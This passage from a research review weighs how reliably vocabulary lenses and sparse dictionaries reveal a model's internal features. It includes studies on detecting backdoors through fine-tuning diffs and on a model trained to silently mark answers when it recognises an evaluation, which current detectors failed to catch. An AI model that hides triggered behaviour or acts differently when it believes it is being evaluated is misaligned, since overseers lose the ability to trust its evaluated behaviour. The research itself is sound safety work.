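| Accuracy of written descriptions at predicting when an entry is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe that uses a single entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal editing test bears most directly on premise 5. It copies the strengths of selected entries from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan without changing the city's other attributes. The choice of which entries to copy is learned in training, so many imprecise directions can together produce the right change. A successful edit through a dictionary is therefore poor evidence that its individual directions are the ones the model uses.

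Directions "kept near random" may still have learned something useful. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. If the starting directions were uniformly random in the layer's 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to any given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Turning that direction as far as allowed toward the feature would raise the cosine to about 0.67, which is a substantial overlap but would fail the test used for planted features.

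The result also depends on the task. At another layer and in Llama-3-8B, causal editing scores were near 0.5 for both trained and constrained dictionaries, so the test was not very informative there. Shi and colleagues point to a stricter experiment on GPT-2 small that allowed edits to only a few entries. In that experiment, a dictionary with completely frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones. Limiting the number of edits makes it harder for many poor directions to combine to match the effect of a good one.

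Controls can overturn apparent successes of vocabulary projections too. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on, by decoding the differences between a backdoored model and the original into words. Its best method ranked a word naming the backdoor among the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In one case, a method ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model, where it triggered no hidden behaviour.

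### Misses and false readings

Tests that compare lenses on known hidden steps, such as "Mars" in a two-fact question, mostly measure how often a lens misses a concept. The concept is meant to be present in every prompt, so a lens that always displayed "Mars" would score perfectly on that question. Measuring false readings as well requires similar prompts in which the concept is absent.

False readings matter most for rare concepts. Suppose a concept is active in 100 of 10,000 texts, and a lens displays its word in 80 of them, but also in 2 per cent of the other texts. The lens then gives 80 correct readings and 198 false ones, so only 29 per cent of its readings are correct. Seeing the word at several layers may not make a reading much more reliable, because *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* found that the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers.

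A lens can miss features that a model represents, so researchers can't conclude from the lens's output alone that a feature is absent. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts how many of the J-lens's top ten tokens are words such as "false", "wrong" or their Chinese equivalents while Qwen3-8B responds. A low count could mean that the model does not represent a claim as false, or that it does so in a way the lens misses.

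Comparing a lens with another method is only a partial check. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the logit lens to judge whether a model had already settled on the correct answer at each step of its reasoning. It compared the results with those from Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into another prompt and has the model generate text from it. At mid-depth the two methods agreed on 75.6 per cent of steps, and in nearly all the other cases only Patchscopes found the correct answer. The lens may have missed the answer, or the model may have worked it out while processing the Patchscopes prompt. The logit lens agreed with a tuned lens at least 99.2 per cent of the time, but these methods are similar and can share errors.

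*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the required test. It examines whether interpretability methods can detect when a model recognises that it is being evaluated but does not say so. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from discussing the evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. The sign then serves as a label for each response.

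The label works roughly as intended. When the model was told that it belonged to the fictional family, it added the sign on 99.7 per cent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but on only 14.8 per cent of real user conversations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5 to 94.3 per cent when the model was also told in the prompt that this was an evaluation.

The researchers then took activations from before the sign appeared and scored them with 22 versions of a J-lens reading, each based on the total probability of groups of words about evaluation or deployment. They measured how well each score separated responses with the sign from responses without it using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen response with the sign scores higher than one without. Chance is 0.5, and both misses and false readings lower the AUC. Neither the J-lens nor the probes and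 activation-reading models they also tested consistently did better than chance.

This is a serious negative result for the J-lens as a detector, but it concerns one abstract concept in one specially trained model. Donnelly and colleagues also fitted the lens to the original model, before this training. Some activations may come from before the model recognised the test, when there was nothing yet to detect. AUC combines false positives and false negatives into one number, so it does not show how often a word in a top-ten list is wrong.

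No one appears to have run the full test. It would need a language model with many planted features, some with a matching output word and some without, and a record of which features are active at each token. Researchers could then count misses and false readings for every layer and list length, and compare the counts with those for random directions. They would also have to check that the model uses the planted features, since failing to show an unused feature would not count as an error.

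### How researchers read the evidence

Neel Nanda gives the optimistic reading in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful, if imperfect, access to it. In multi-step arithmetic, the J-lens showed the intermediate results in separate bands of layers, in the order a calculation would produce them. Concept directions obtained by comparing average activations, without the J-lens, worked in the same bands. Errors peculiar to the J-lens can't easily explain that agreement.

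Templeton and colleagues were similarly optimistic about sparse autoencoders in 2024, because many of the features they found had clear meanings and changed the model's behaviour in ways that fit those meanings. They acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

On a sceptical reading, such evidence is too easy to obtain. Korznikov and colleagues argue that one can't tell from the standard scores whether a dictionary has learned meaningful features, though they direct this criticism at the tests rather than at sparse autoencoders. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods can't yet reliably detect unspoken evaluation awareness, even when the cues are simple. Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a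 network, and cite calls for falsifiable, reproducible claims. Shi and colleagues note that the J-lens study used proprietary models and say they found no replication of it, although Nanda's team did replicate its core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B.

In much of this disagreement, the two sides are addressing different claims in the table. The best evidence for the J-lens is that swapping certain concepts changes a model's answer as predicted. This supports causal use, but it doesn't establish identification or reliable detection, which are what the sceptics mostly doubt. For an arbitrary word in a lens reading, premise 5 remains an assumption until someone intervenes on that word's direction and compares the effect with suitable controls.
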